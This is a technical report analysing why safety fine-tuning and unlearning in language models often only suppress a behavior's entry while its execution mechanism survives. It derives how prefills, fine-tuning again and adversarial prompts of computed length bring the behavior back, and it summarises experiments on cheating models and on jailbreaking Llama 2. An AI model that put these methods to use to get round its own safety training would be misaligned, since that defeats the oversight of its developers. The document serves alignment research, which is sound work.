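# What has to change inside a generative model for the removal of a behavior to last

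## Entering a behavior and carrying it out

A generative model learns a probability distribution over outputs, such as texts or images, and samples from it to produce new ones. After training, developers sometimes want to remove a behavior, such as a language model explaining how to build a weapon or reciting a copyrighted novel. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The behavior then disappears from their tests but often comes back when a user words the request differently or someone trains the model a little more. One explanation is that a behavior has two parts, starting it and carrying it out, and that training against the behavior may change only the start.

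### Text, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a loop that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out in the same way. For an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

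P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on the text already generated. The same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) compute an answer that opens with an apology and one that opens with "Step one", but the two answers continue from different contexts. Diffusion language models, which Baptista and colleagues also describe, generate a whole block of text together instead of going from left to right.

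### Two factors and a rhyming model

Let z record whether a given behavior has begun, with z = 1 if it has and z = 0 if it has not. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over the two values of z

We call P(z = 1 | x) the entry probability. We call P(y | x, z = 1), together with the computation that produces it, the execution mechanism.

Take a model that starts to answer in rhyme with probability 0.30 and, once started, rhymes well with probability 0.80. If its prose answers never contain good rhymes, then 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of its answers are good rhymes. Now suppose two teams each try to stop the rhyming. One team's training lowers the entry probability to 0.03 and leaves the 0.80 alone. The other team's training leaves the 0.30 alone and lowers the success rate after entry to 0.08. Both models now produce good rhymes 2.4% of the time, and a test that counts good rhymes cannot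 tell them apart, because the count fixes only the product of the two numbers. (Counting attempts would help: the second team's model still launches into verse 30% of the time, mostly bad verse.)

The difference between the two teams' models appears when something else causes the entry. With a prompt that raises the entry probability to 0.90, the first team's model rhymes well 72% of the time and the second team's 7.2%. If someone writes the opening line of verse into the model's answer, the rates are 80% and 8%. Starting the model inside the behavior this way is called forced entry, and the text placed at the start of the answer is called a prefill.

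Real models can look much like the first team's. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) worked with small open models that had no training as assistants, and mentions in passing that they rhymed 0% of the time on bare prompts and 78% of the time after priming with a poem. The weights were the same, so whatever computes a rhyme was already there before the priming. But the two figures do not cleanly separate the factors, because the execution mechanism also depends on x. A half-finished poem brings the entry probability close to one, and it also supplies a metre and a rhyme scheme, which may well improve the rhyming itself.

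*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports an experiment that is cleaner because it keeps the question fixed. After applying an unlearning procedure aimed at facts about invented authors, the experimenters asked the model for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. On its own, the model had largely stopped producing the stock sentence that contains the answer. When the experimenters supplied that sentence up to the word "is", the model filled in the supposedly forgotten name at a rate of about 0.9. The supplied words only restate the question, so they changed where the model started its answer but gave it hardly any new information about the name.

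The exit probability is the chance, at each step after a behavior begins, that the model abandons it. Suppose the rhyming model at first never drops a verse, and fine-tuning then gives it an exit probability of 0.05 per token. The chance that it is still writing verse after thirty tokens is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so forced entry now yields good rhymes about 17% of the time instead of 80%. The model still rhymes as well as before while it stays in verse. Because P(y | x, z = 1) includes the effect of exits, a fall in that factor could mean either that the model has lost the skill or that it has learned to stop early.

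Developers can train such exits on purpose. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They then cut the cheating answers off at random points and had the model continue from there, as well as from clean starts, rewarding it for reaching the true answer. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, this reduced the share of questions on which the hint changed a right answer to the planted one from 70.3% to 2.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced it to 5.9%. The model began the tested answers itself, so these rates reflect both how often it started to cheat and how often it stopped partway.

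### What stays fixed when something else changes

The formula with z holds for any distribution and any choice of z, even if z records only whether the answer's first letter is a vowel. So the formula alone is no reason to expect that lowering one factor will leave the other unchanged. That further property is modularity, which means that one factor of a causal process can change while the others stay the same.

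The idea comes from research on causation. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) states it as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism therefore does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about them. The paper uses this principle to derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in only a few of its causal factors.

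Rain and umbrellas make the standard example, which Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, use. Rain causes people to open umbrellas. If the weather turns wetter, people respond to rain as they did before, and there are simply more open umbrellas. If somebody goes round opening umbrellas, it rains no more than it did. With some invented numbers:

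| | Drier month | Wetter month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Chance of an open umbrella when it rains | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance of an open umbrella when it is dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an open umbrella overall | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Chance of rain given an open umbrella | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Chance of rain given no open umbrella | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The top three rows together describe the month completely, and so do the bottom three. When the weather changes, only one number in the top half changes, while every number in the bottom half does. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) makes the general point that a joint distribution has many factorizations, but only one has factors that match the mechanisms behind the data, and the others are "entangled".

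Data from a single month cannot show which half of the table is the causal one. In simulations by Bengio and colleagues, models built in the right and wrong causal directions fitted the original data equally well. After the experimenters changed the distribution of the cause, the model with the right direction adapted faster, with most of the gap in the first 10 to 20 examples. A short proof about which factors receive any gradient explains why. This is the practical appeal of modularity. According to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), only part of a causal model needs adapting after a shift, whereas a non-causal model needs adapting throughout.

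Entering a behavior and carrying it out may not be handled by separate parts of a language model. Factors of a distribution, causal mechanisms in the world and parts of a network are easily confused. A factor is a piece of algebra. A causal mechanism is a process, such as people reaching for umbrellas when they get wet. A part of a network is a set of weights, or the activity those weights produce. Human writers may well settle on verse before they look for rhymes, and their text will reflect that. A network trained on the text has to match the resulting distribution, but this doesn't require one set of weights for choosing verse and another for rhyming.

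Researchers have at least identified some of the computation that carries out a behavior. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models the first line of a couplet and let them write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel. Near the end of the second line, internal features that track the end of a line of poetry led the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound to match. When the researchers swapped in a different sound at that spot, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies attention heads and layers in Gemma2 9B that contribute most to producing a rhyme.

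None of this shows that the choice to write verse is located somewhere else. The Qwen-3 circuit depends on features that detect being inside a poem, so entry and execution may rely on some of the same components. Locations also vary between models. Researchers at Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words at the line break before it writes the line. Jacopin replaced the entire internal state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with the state from a poem that called for another rhyme, and the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Stored knowledge in general also seems to be spread out. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes facts in language models as entangled with one another across shared weights.

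A model that writes from left to right has one kind of modularity built in. It takes earlier tokens as input, so they cause later ones. If z depends only on the opening words, then writing those words into the answer sets z without changing any weights, and the distribution of what follows that opening cannot change. (The 0.80 is an average over the openings the model would have produced by itself, so a particular forced opening may give a higher or lower value.) Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, because it changes weights that both factors depend on.

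That makes a network like a system with a hidden common cause, which causality researchers treat with caution. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) still has to assume that shifts in the underlying mechanisms are sparse and independent, and it distinguishes these from the shifts observed after hidden causes and selection have had their effect. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, contrast E = mc², which should hold whatever else changes, with an equation for 5% yearly GDP growth, which may fit a country's records well but fail when conditions change. "Rhymes well 80% of the time once started" could be either kind of regularity, and the only way to find out is to cut, edit or retrain the particular model.

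### Suppression and removal

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline certain requests. A typical training example pairs a request with an answer that declines from the first word, so the training directly affects whether the model enters the behavior. Its effect on how the model carries out the behavior depends on whether the training also covers that part. He et al. build on an earlier finding that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the output.

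Unlearning is a more contested word. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, use it broadly, for removing data, knowledge or behaviors from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose that a model trained on a dataset D has unlearned a subset F only if it is approximately indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Refusal, output suppression and fact editing would then need other names. Yoon, Jun and No have a point about evidence, since a model that fails to answer a test question may still have the knowledge, and paraphrases or a little extra training often bring the answer back.

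The strict definition of unlearning is less useful for behaviors, though, because it concerns training data. Help with bomb-making can't be traced to an exact list of training documents, and someone has to decide whether the target is only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. If a model trained without F could still give that help, strict unlearning of F would require keeping the ability. It is more useful here to define unlearning broadly, as editing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability.

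In this report, a change is suppression if the behavior no longer appears but the execution mechanism remains, and removal if the execution mechanism itself no longer works. Cutting the rhyming model's entry probability to 0.03 is suppression, while cutting its success rate after entry to 0.08 is removal, or a large step toward it, provided the rate fell because the model lost skill and not because it exited the behavior. Shankar and colleagues describe a middle level, in which the internal representations are weaker but partly recoverable. They use "true forgetting" only for a model equivalent to one that never saw the data, which none of the methods they reviewed achieved.

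The distinction matters even for retraining without the unwanted data. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers to make each model forget one class. They then identified internal features specific to that class and steered an intermediate layer of the edited model using the original model's values for those features. With most methods, this raised accuracy on the forgotten class from near zero to high levels. One method retrained a general pretrained model on everything except the forgotten class. When that class consisted of bird pictures, the model's accuracy on it was 0% before steering and 96% to 99.6% after, presumably because the general pretraining had already taught it what birds look like. With a method that resets layers, accuracy stayed at 0% even after steering.

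The restoration test imports feature values from the original model and amplifies them tenfold, so a high score shows that the edited model's later layers can still turn those features into the right label. The score is weaker evidence that the earlier layers still compute the features on their own.

### Kinds of access

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what people can do to the model. Shankar and colleagues use the three classes common in computer security, running from an attacker who can only send queries to one who holds the weights. For a copyrighted text that someone might extract by prompting, they judge suppression sufficient. For hazardous knowledge they ask for true forgetting. Their classes are rather coarse for separating entry from execution, since they put no line between choosing a prompt and writing the start of the answer. A finer list has five kinds of access:

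| Access | What a person can do | Effect on the rhyming model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Ask in the usual way | Entry and execution stay as training left them |
| Chosen prompts | Search for wordings, add examples or context | Mainly raises the entry probability |
| Control of the answer's opening | Supply a prefill | Sets z = 1 directly |
| Edits to internals | Change activations or weights by hand | Can raise entry, block exits or reconnect a disabled mechanism |
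| Retraining | Fine-tune the model again | Can change everything above, and can rebuild a lost skill |

Each item on the list does not necessarily include the ones before it. A company may sell fine-tuning on its own servers without letting customers see the weights or write the start of an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights has all five.

Retraining need not be hostile, either. He and colleagues test whether a suppressed behavior returns after more training on the data that first caused it, and separately after training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, as an ordinary customer might do. Their recovery training held up best in most settings, but for the cheating behavior on the smaller Qwen3-4B, plain fine-tuning on correct answers held up better after training on a large amount of the original data.

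Retraining is also the only kind of access that can eventually undo any removal, because enough data will teach almost any skill to a model that never had it. A relearning test, which briefly retrains an edited model and measures how quickly the behavior returns, therefore needs a comparison with a similar model that never learned the behavior. If the edited model can rhyme again after fifty examples and the comparison model needs fifty thousand, most of the execution mechanism probably survived the edit.

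## What training objectives change, by derivation

For some kinds of training, algebra shows which of the two factors will change. It is easiest in an idealized model where one set of parameters, a, controls whether the model starts a verse, and a separate set, b, controls how the verse continues. Real networks share weights between starting and continuing a verse, so the idealized case shows only the direct effect of training on each.

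### Fine-tuning on example texts

Training computes a gradient, which is the slope of some loss with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way downhill. When the training data are example texts, the loss on one example is −log P(y | x), which splits into

−log P(z | x) − log P(y | x, z)

The parameters a appear only in the first term and b only in the second.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the expected gradient on one module of a model is zero if the module has learned its conditional distribution correctly, it takes the right causes as inputs, and the true conditional distribution is the same in the new data as in the old. For a module parameter b and a given input z, the expected gradient is the sum over all outputs y of P(y | z) × ∂ log P(y | z)/∂b, where the first P is the data's distribution and the second is the model's. If the two distributions agree, each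 term reduces to ∂P(y | z)/∂b. The sum is then the derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

For the rhyming model, let b be the log-odds of a good rhyme once a verse has begun, and suppose the success rate starts at 0.80. Each good verse in the data raises b by 0.2 and each bad verse lowers it by 0.8, so the changes cancel when there are four good verses for every bad one. If developers fine-tune on texts where verse is rarer but rhymes just as well, the entry probability therefore falls while b stays the same on average.

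Refusal training usually gives b no gradient at all, because its examples contain none of the unwanted behavior and so no term with P(y | x, z = 1) enters the loss. This is true even if the model had not learned to rhyme well.

Bengio and colleagues use the result to explain why causal models adapted faster in their simulations. If a cause A and an effect B each have ten possible values, P(A) has 9 free parameters and P(B | A) has 90, nine for each value of A, for a total of 99. When only P(A) changes, the causal factorization has 9 parameters to re-estimate. The reversed factorization has all 99 to re-estimate, because both P(B) and P(A | B) change. Across 10,000 simulated runs with such a change, the causal model's early lead disappeared as both models were trained on more data.

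The parameter count is suggestive, but Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, call that reasoning "not rigorous", because standard bounds on learning speed do not depend on how many parameters have to move. In their analysis, the relevant quantity is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the new optimum. For variables with K values, a change in the cause puts the reversed model at least K times as far from its optimum as the causal one, by that measure. There is no such guarantee for a change in the effect. When they replaced the effect's distribution with one independent of the cause, the reversed model sometimes adapted faster. Entry corresponds to the cause here, so the case for a quick, local change is strongest for entry, and changing entry also leaves the skill in place.

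### Punishing the start

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer y receives a reward r(y), and training raises the expected reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, so that training maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers from the new model π. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and β sets its price. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers. With the penalty, the optimum is

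π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a compact proof. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

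Now suppose the reward depends only on whether the behavior began, with r₁ for any verse and r₀ for anything else. Every answer in verse then gets the same multiplier, exp(r₁/β)/Z, and so does the total probability of verse. Dividing one by the other, the multiplier cancels:

π*(y | x, z = 1) = π*(y | x) / π*(z = 1 | x) = π₀(y | x) / π₀(z = 1 | x) = π₀(y | x, z = 1)

So the optimum leaves the execution mechanism's distribution unchanged and multiplies the odds of entry by exp((r₁ − r₀)/β). With a reward of −1 for verse, 0 for prose and β = 0.1, that factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. Applying it to the original odds of 0.30/0.70 lowers the entry probability from 0.30 to about 0.000019, while the execution probability stays at 0.80.

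A filter on the untouched model would produce the same distribution. The filter samples an answer from the original model and always keeps it if it is prose. If it is verse, the filter keeps it with probability e⁻¹⁰ and otherwise draws again. The filter checks only whether an answer is verse, so it cannot make the surviving verses worse. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) do something similar for models whose weights they cannot change. They run several copies of a task at once and duplicate the promising ones more often, which approximates the optimum of reinforcement learning without training the underlying model.

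The probability of entry also never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the general result that if the original model gives every action some probability, so does the optimum. In that paper the property is useful because it stops the trained model from collapsing onto a few outputs, but it is a drawback when the goal is to remove a behavior. The formula also holds separately for each prompt, so a prompt that makes the original model almost certain to write verse can undo much of the training. If the original model would enter with probability 0.9999, the optimum enters with probability 0.31.

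In principle, a training target can give a banned behavior zero probability. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives no probability to any text with a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts. A similar target for banning verse would leave P(y | x, z = 1) undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. The target therefore doesn't specify what the model should do if someone forces it into verse. An ordinary network can't match the target exactly, because its output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability.

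The same algebra applies to strategies for solving a problem, not only to single answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the exponential formula for a model's distribution over strategies and shows that the strategy with the highest reward can take nearly all the probability, while the others keep a small remainder.

### Punishing the content

The result changes if the reward depends on how well the model performs the behavior. Suppose well-rhymed answers get a reward of −1, while bad verse and prose get 0. The optimum multiplies the probability of well-rhymed answers by e⁻¹⁰ and then rescales all probabilities so they sum to 1.

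| Reward | Entry | Success after entry | Good rhymes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 24% |
| −1 for any verse | 0.000019 | 0.80 | 0.0016% |
| −1 for a good rhyme only | 0.079 | 0.00018 | 0.0014% |

The two penalties produce nearly the same rate of good rhymes, but with forced entry the first model rhymes well 80% of the time and the second 0.018%. (Even the second result may fall short of removal. A model that reliably avoids rhymes may still compute which words rhyme.)

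Training may stop long before it reaches that third row, though. Suppose gradient steps adjust only the log-odds of entry and the log-odds of success, with equal step sizes and no KL penalty. Initially, the slope on entry is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.168 and the slope on success is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.048, so entry moves three and a half times as fast. When the rate of good rhymes has fallen from 24% to 2.4%, entry is about 0.037 and success after entry is still about 0.66. Longer training would lower success further. The equal step sizes are an assumption, and in a real network either factor could be easier to move.

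### A rare behavior gets little training

Reinforcement learning on language models is usually on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just generated itself. The expected reward is

P(z = 1) × E[r | z = 1] + P(z = 0) × E[r | z = 0]

The parameters b affect only E[r | z = 1], so the slope of E[r] with respect to b is P(z = 1) × ∂E[r | z = 1]/∂b. The KL penalty splits in the same way, so the whole gradient on execution is multiplied by the entry probability, P(z = 1).

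At an entry probability of 0.000019, this factor is about 15,000 times smaller than it was at 0.30. The model writes a verse about once in 51,000 answers, or roughly ten times in half a million. Suppose the developers now add a second penalty of −1 for each good rhyme. The new optimum has a success rate after entry of 0.00018, but lowering the success rate to that level would improve the objective by only about 0.000012, on a scale where the penalty for one verse is 1. Training with a judge of content can change a behavior only if the behavior appears often enough to be scored, and the earlier training has made it rare.

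*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives a token-by-token version of this argument. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. Let hₜ be the expected harm score of the finished answer over the model's possible continuations of the first t tokens. Each new token can raise or lower hₜ, but the average change over the possible next tokens is zero. The finished answer's harm score is h₀ plus the changes from all its tokens.

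To get the gradient, Young multiplies that sum by the slopes of the tokens' log-probabilities and takes the average. Most of the products vanish, because a change in hₜ from an earlier token is already fixed when the model draws the current one, and changes from later tokens average to zero. This leaves, at each position, the covariance between hₜ and the slope of the current token's log-probability, averaged over the beginnings that the model writes. If the opening determines the harm score, hₜ no longer depends on which token comes next, so the covariance is zero and the later positions get no gradient from the harm score. Young calls the last position that still affects the harm score the harm horizon.

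The derivation also limits how much training with a judge of content can change the model at each position. The variance of the harm score splits into a share for each position, and Young proves that the size of a position's gradient is at most proportional to the square root of its share. For the original rhyming model with a penalty on good rhymes, the total variance is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. The choice to begin a verse accounts for 0.134 of it and the success of the verse for 0.048. The share for execution is the entry probability times s(1 − s), where s is the success rate, so it also shrinks when the model is very good at the behavior. If the model rhymed 99.9% of the time, the share would be 0.0003 even with entry at 0.30, because the training samples would include almost no failed verses to compare with the successful ones.

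Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimization, is too strong as a general statement. Under the theorem, later positions get no gradient if early tokens determine the harm score, and the third row of the table above is a case where they don't. For behaviors where the details decide whether an answer does any harm, training with a careful judge of content can change execution, provided it starts while entry is still common.

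All of these zeros are also averages. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end of an answer pushes nearly all of its tokens in the same direction. When a well-rhymed verse gets −1, the update makes every token in it less likely, including the rhymes. A flat penalty on verse also makes the bad rhymes in badly rhymed verses less likely, so the effects on rhyming cancel over many samples. With only ten verses in a training run, they may not cancel well.

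### Training from inside the behavior

The gradient depends on the entry probability because the model samples its own openings, so one remedy is to take the openings from another source. Young proposes adding a penalty computed on openings from a fixed collection of harmful text. At each position, the penalty grows as the model assigns less probability to recovery tokens, such as the "Sorry" that might begin a refusal. Because the collection does not depend on how often the model enters the behavior, the gradient does not vanish even when entry is very rare. The recovery training of He and colleagues, which restarted models from partly written cheating answers, uses the same idea.

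Past the harm horizon, the exact solution to Young's objective raises the original model's log-odds of producing a recovery token by the strength of the penalty. If the original probability is 0.001 and the strength is 5 at every position, the new probability is 0.13 per token. Less than 2% of verses would then go thirty tokens without a recovery token.

But the solution is another exponential reweighting, and it treats all the non-recovery tokens alike, so their relative probabilities don't change. The penalty raises the exit probability but leaves the rest of the execution mechanism in place. At least in the idealized case, someone who can block the recovery tokens would get the original continuation back.

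### Preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one unwanted, without sampling from the model. Its loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the unwanted one, compared with the original model. If the unwanted answer is a full verse, its log-probability is log P(z = 1 | x) + log P(y | x, z = 1). The second term gives a gradient on b that is not multiplied by the entry probability.

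DPO differs greatly from on-policy training because it can keep training execution long after the model has stopped producing the behavior, provided the developer puts complete unwanted answers into the pairs. It gives each pair a weight that starts at 0.50 and shrinks as training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the unwanted one. With β at 0.1, if entry alone falls from 0.30 to 0.000019, the weight drops only to 0.27.

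The effect then depends on which unwanted answers the developer uses. If they are a fair sample of the model's own verses, good and bad, the first pushes on b cancel on average, for the same reason as in Bengio and colleagues' proof. If they are all well rhymed, each pair lowers the success rate.

In practice, preference training still seems to act mostly on the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the model's confidence. Once a refusal or a harmful reply is under way, the original model already gives high probability to each next token. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score in the output layer is one minus its probability, so a token with probability 0.99 has a slope of only 0.01. The paper proves that when the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, they contribute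 little to the gradient, both in DPO and in fine-tuning on example refusals. It also proves that the model's distributions over those tokens stay close to the original through a limited number of training steps.

The theorem's premise holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in two Llama models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, but the paper describes values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the theorem's bound on the slopes is too loose to guarantee anything. The theorem also limits the total change in the weights, so it describes light fine-tuning. With longer training on unwanted answers, the effect could reinforce itself, because a token's slope steepens as its probability falls, which makes the probability fall faster.

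*ConfPO* (2025) also reports that tokens the model is confident about have small gradients in preference training, and that training only on low-confidence tokens aligned models better than training on all tokens. However, this method would probably skip much of a fluently written unwanted answer. The preference data may also contribute, since *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that the early part of two answers is often enough to tell which one is better.

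*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues) gives a looser argument for the same pattern. It argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens is diluted. This is less convincing as a full explanation, because pretraining has the same structure and still teaches models to write the later parts of a text well.

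Another weakness of preference pairs is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that this ties the two probabilities together during training, so the unwanted answer can become more likely as long as the preferred one gains more.

### Shared weights and unfinished training

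In a real network, the gradient on entry also changes weights that execution uses. Rhyming can therefore drift even if the dataset contains no verse, and no example would correct it.

Young analyzes mild training with shared weights. The total weight change depends on the gradients from all positions, so the distribution of later tokens can change even when those positions have no gradient of their own. Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with harm and calls them safety-irrelevant. The proof assumes that nothing after the harm horizon affects the harm score, so it cannot show whether the skill got worse. Similarly, if a model's rhymes got worse by accident, a score that only detects whether the output is verse would not change. Young's testable prediction is that safety-trained models should differ from their original versions late in an answer but be no more likely to break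 off a harmful one.

Training also stops before it reaches its optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a model's shortfall from the best possible value of the objective as exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence splits into an entry term and an execution term, which covers what follows entry. The execution term is again multiplied by the current entry probability.

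With the flat penalty of −1 on verse, the original rhyming model starts with a shortfall of 0.264, all of it from entry. When the entry probability has fallen to 0.03, the shortfall is 0.019, so training has made 93% of the possible improvement. Developers who stop when the objective levels off could easily end up with an entry probability hundreds of times higher than at the optimum.

The same split shows how weakly the KL penalty protects the skill. If a side effect of the shared weights halved the success rate after entry from 0.80 to 0.40, the shortfall would grow by 0.001 at an entry probability of 0.03, and by less than a millionth at 0.000019. Further training would therefore push only very weakly toward repairing the damage.

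## Prompts and context cues that raise the entry probability again

Training can make a behavior very rare without making it impossible, and anyone writing prompts can look for one that makes the behavior common again. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) worked out how long such a prompt has to be if the model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one.

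### How a prompt reweights a mixture

Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over texts as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has written a prompt. So α plays the part of the entry probability and P₋ that of the execution mechanism. The mixture covers whole texts, though, including the user's words. Here z describes the text as a whole, whereas for the rhyming model it described how the answer began.

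By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds of P₋ to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that P₋ would produce much more readily than P₊ therefore moves weight to P₋. The two components stay as they were.

The theory guarantees that such prompts exist only if the components differ enough. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if, after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the KL divergence between the two components' next-sentence distributions exceeds β on average over those draws. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.) Each sentence drawn from P₋ then adds more than β nats to the log-odds of P₋ on average, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

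The main theorem also assumes a score for every sentence, from −1 for bad behavior to +1 for good, and requires P₋ to average γ or lower after every possible prompt, for some negative γ. Under these assumptions there is a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences after which the model's next sentence scores below γ + ε on average. The proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from P₋. If the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much, most sufficiently long prompts drawn this way work.

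Take α to be one in a million and let each sentence supply exactly one nat. The log of a million is 13.8, so about 14 sentences give even odds:

| Sentences in the prompt | Chance that an answer comes from P₋ | Chance that the best of 100 answers does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | practically 0 |
| 7 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 14 | 0.55 | practically 0 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |

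When context cues have brought the behavior halfway to even odds, it still appears in only about one in a thousand answers. A tester who tries short prompts could easily conclude that it is gone.

The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If each sentence contributes one nat, an attacker needs just seven more sentences when the behavior is made a thousand times rarer. In the earlier example, the flat penalty on verse multiplied the odds of entry by e⁻¹⁰. Ten such sentences would cancel that penalty, and the rhyming model would again write verse 30% of the time.

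### Protective prefixes, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often put instructions in front of the user's text to keep the model well-behaved. In the mixture model, such a prefix is evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh it. The theorem for this case needs several more assumptions:

- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊ after any text that ends in a badly behaved sentence.
- The evidence for P₊ in each sentence of the prefix averages less than some β′.
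- The variance of the accumulated evidence grows no faster than the length of the text.
- P₋ always gives a badly behaved sentence more probability than P₊ does.

The extra length is then about β′/β sentences for each sentence of the prefix, plus an allowance for chance variation and one sentence to trigger the bad behavior. If both rates are one nat, a ten-sentence prefix raises the length needed for even odds from about 14 sentences to about 25, not counting the allowance for variation.

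In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect as a prefix. An early refusal is text that is likely under P₊, so it makes further refusals more likely. Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can still misalign the model over several turns, but this takes more total text than a single prompt would, and the extra amount grows with the length of the model's replies. A user who can start a new conversation doesn't need the extra text to offset earlier refusals.

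Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest behavior score. A bad answer is returned only if all n are bad, which adds log(n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length. For 100 answers and a β of one nat per sentence, that adds 4.6 sentences, roughly the gap between the two columns of the table. The proof assumes the developer can score answers perfectly, so a real filter would protect less.

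### Experiments on Llama 2

The experiments behind the theory used now-dated LLaMA models from 2023, mainly Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the true P₋ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on statements showing an unwanted trait as a substitute. In the main example, the trait was the negative side of agreeableness. Prompts sampled from the copy made the chat model show the trait after about three sentences, and a protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

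The copy and the chat model differed by about 20 nats per sentence, though some of that probably reflects the style of a few hundred training statements rather than agreeableness. The prompt format also mattered. The successful prompts separated the statements with the turn markers of Llama's chat format, so they resembled a series of messages. When line breaks separated the statements instead, the chat model resisted well enough for the experimenters to use it as their P₊.

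They also estimated that β was five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They conjecture that RLHF may lower α while making the bad component easier to single out. In the one-in-a-million example, three sentences at five nats each would give better than even odds.

### Where the mixture model may not fit

Like the formula with z, the mixture formula fits any distribution, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, so only the assumptions about its parts give it content. The assumption that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt is quite demanding.

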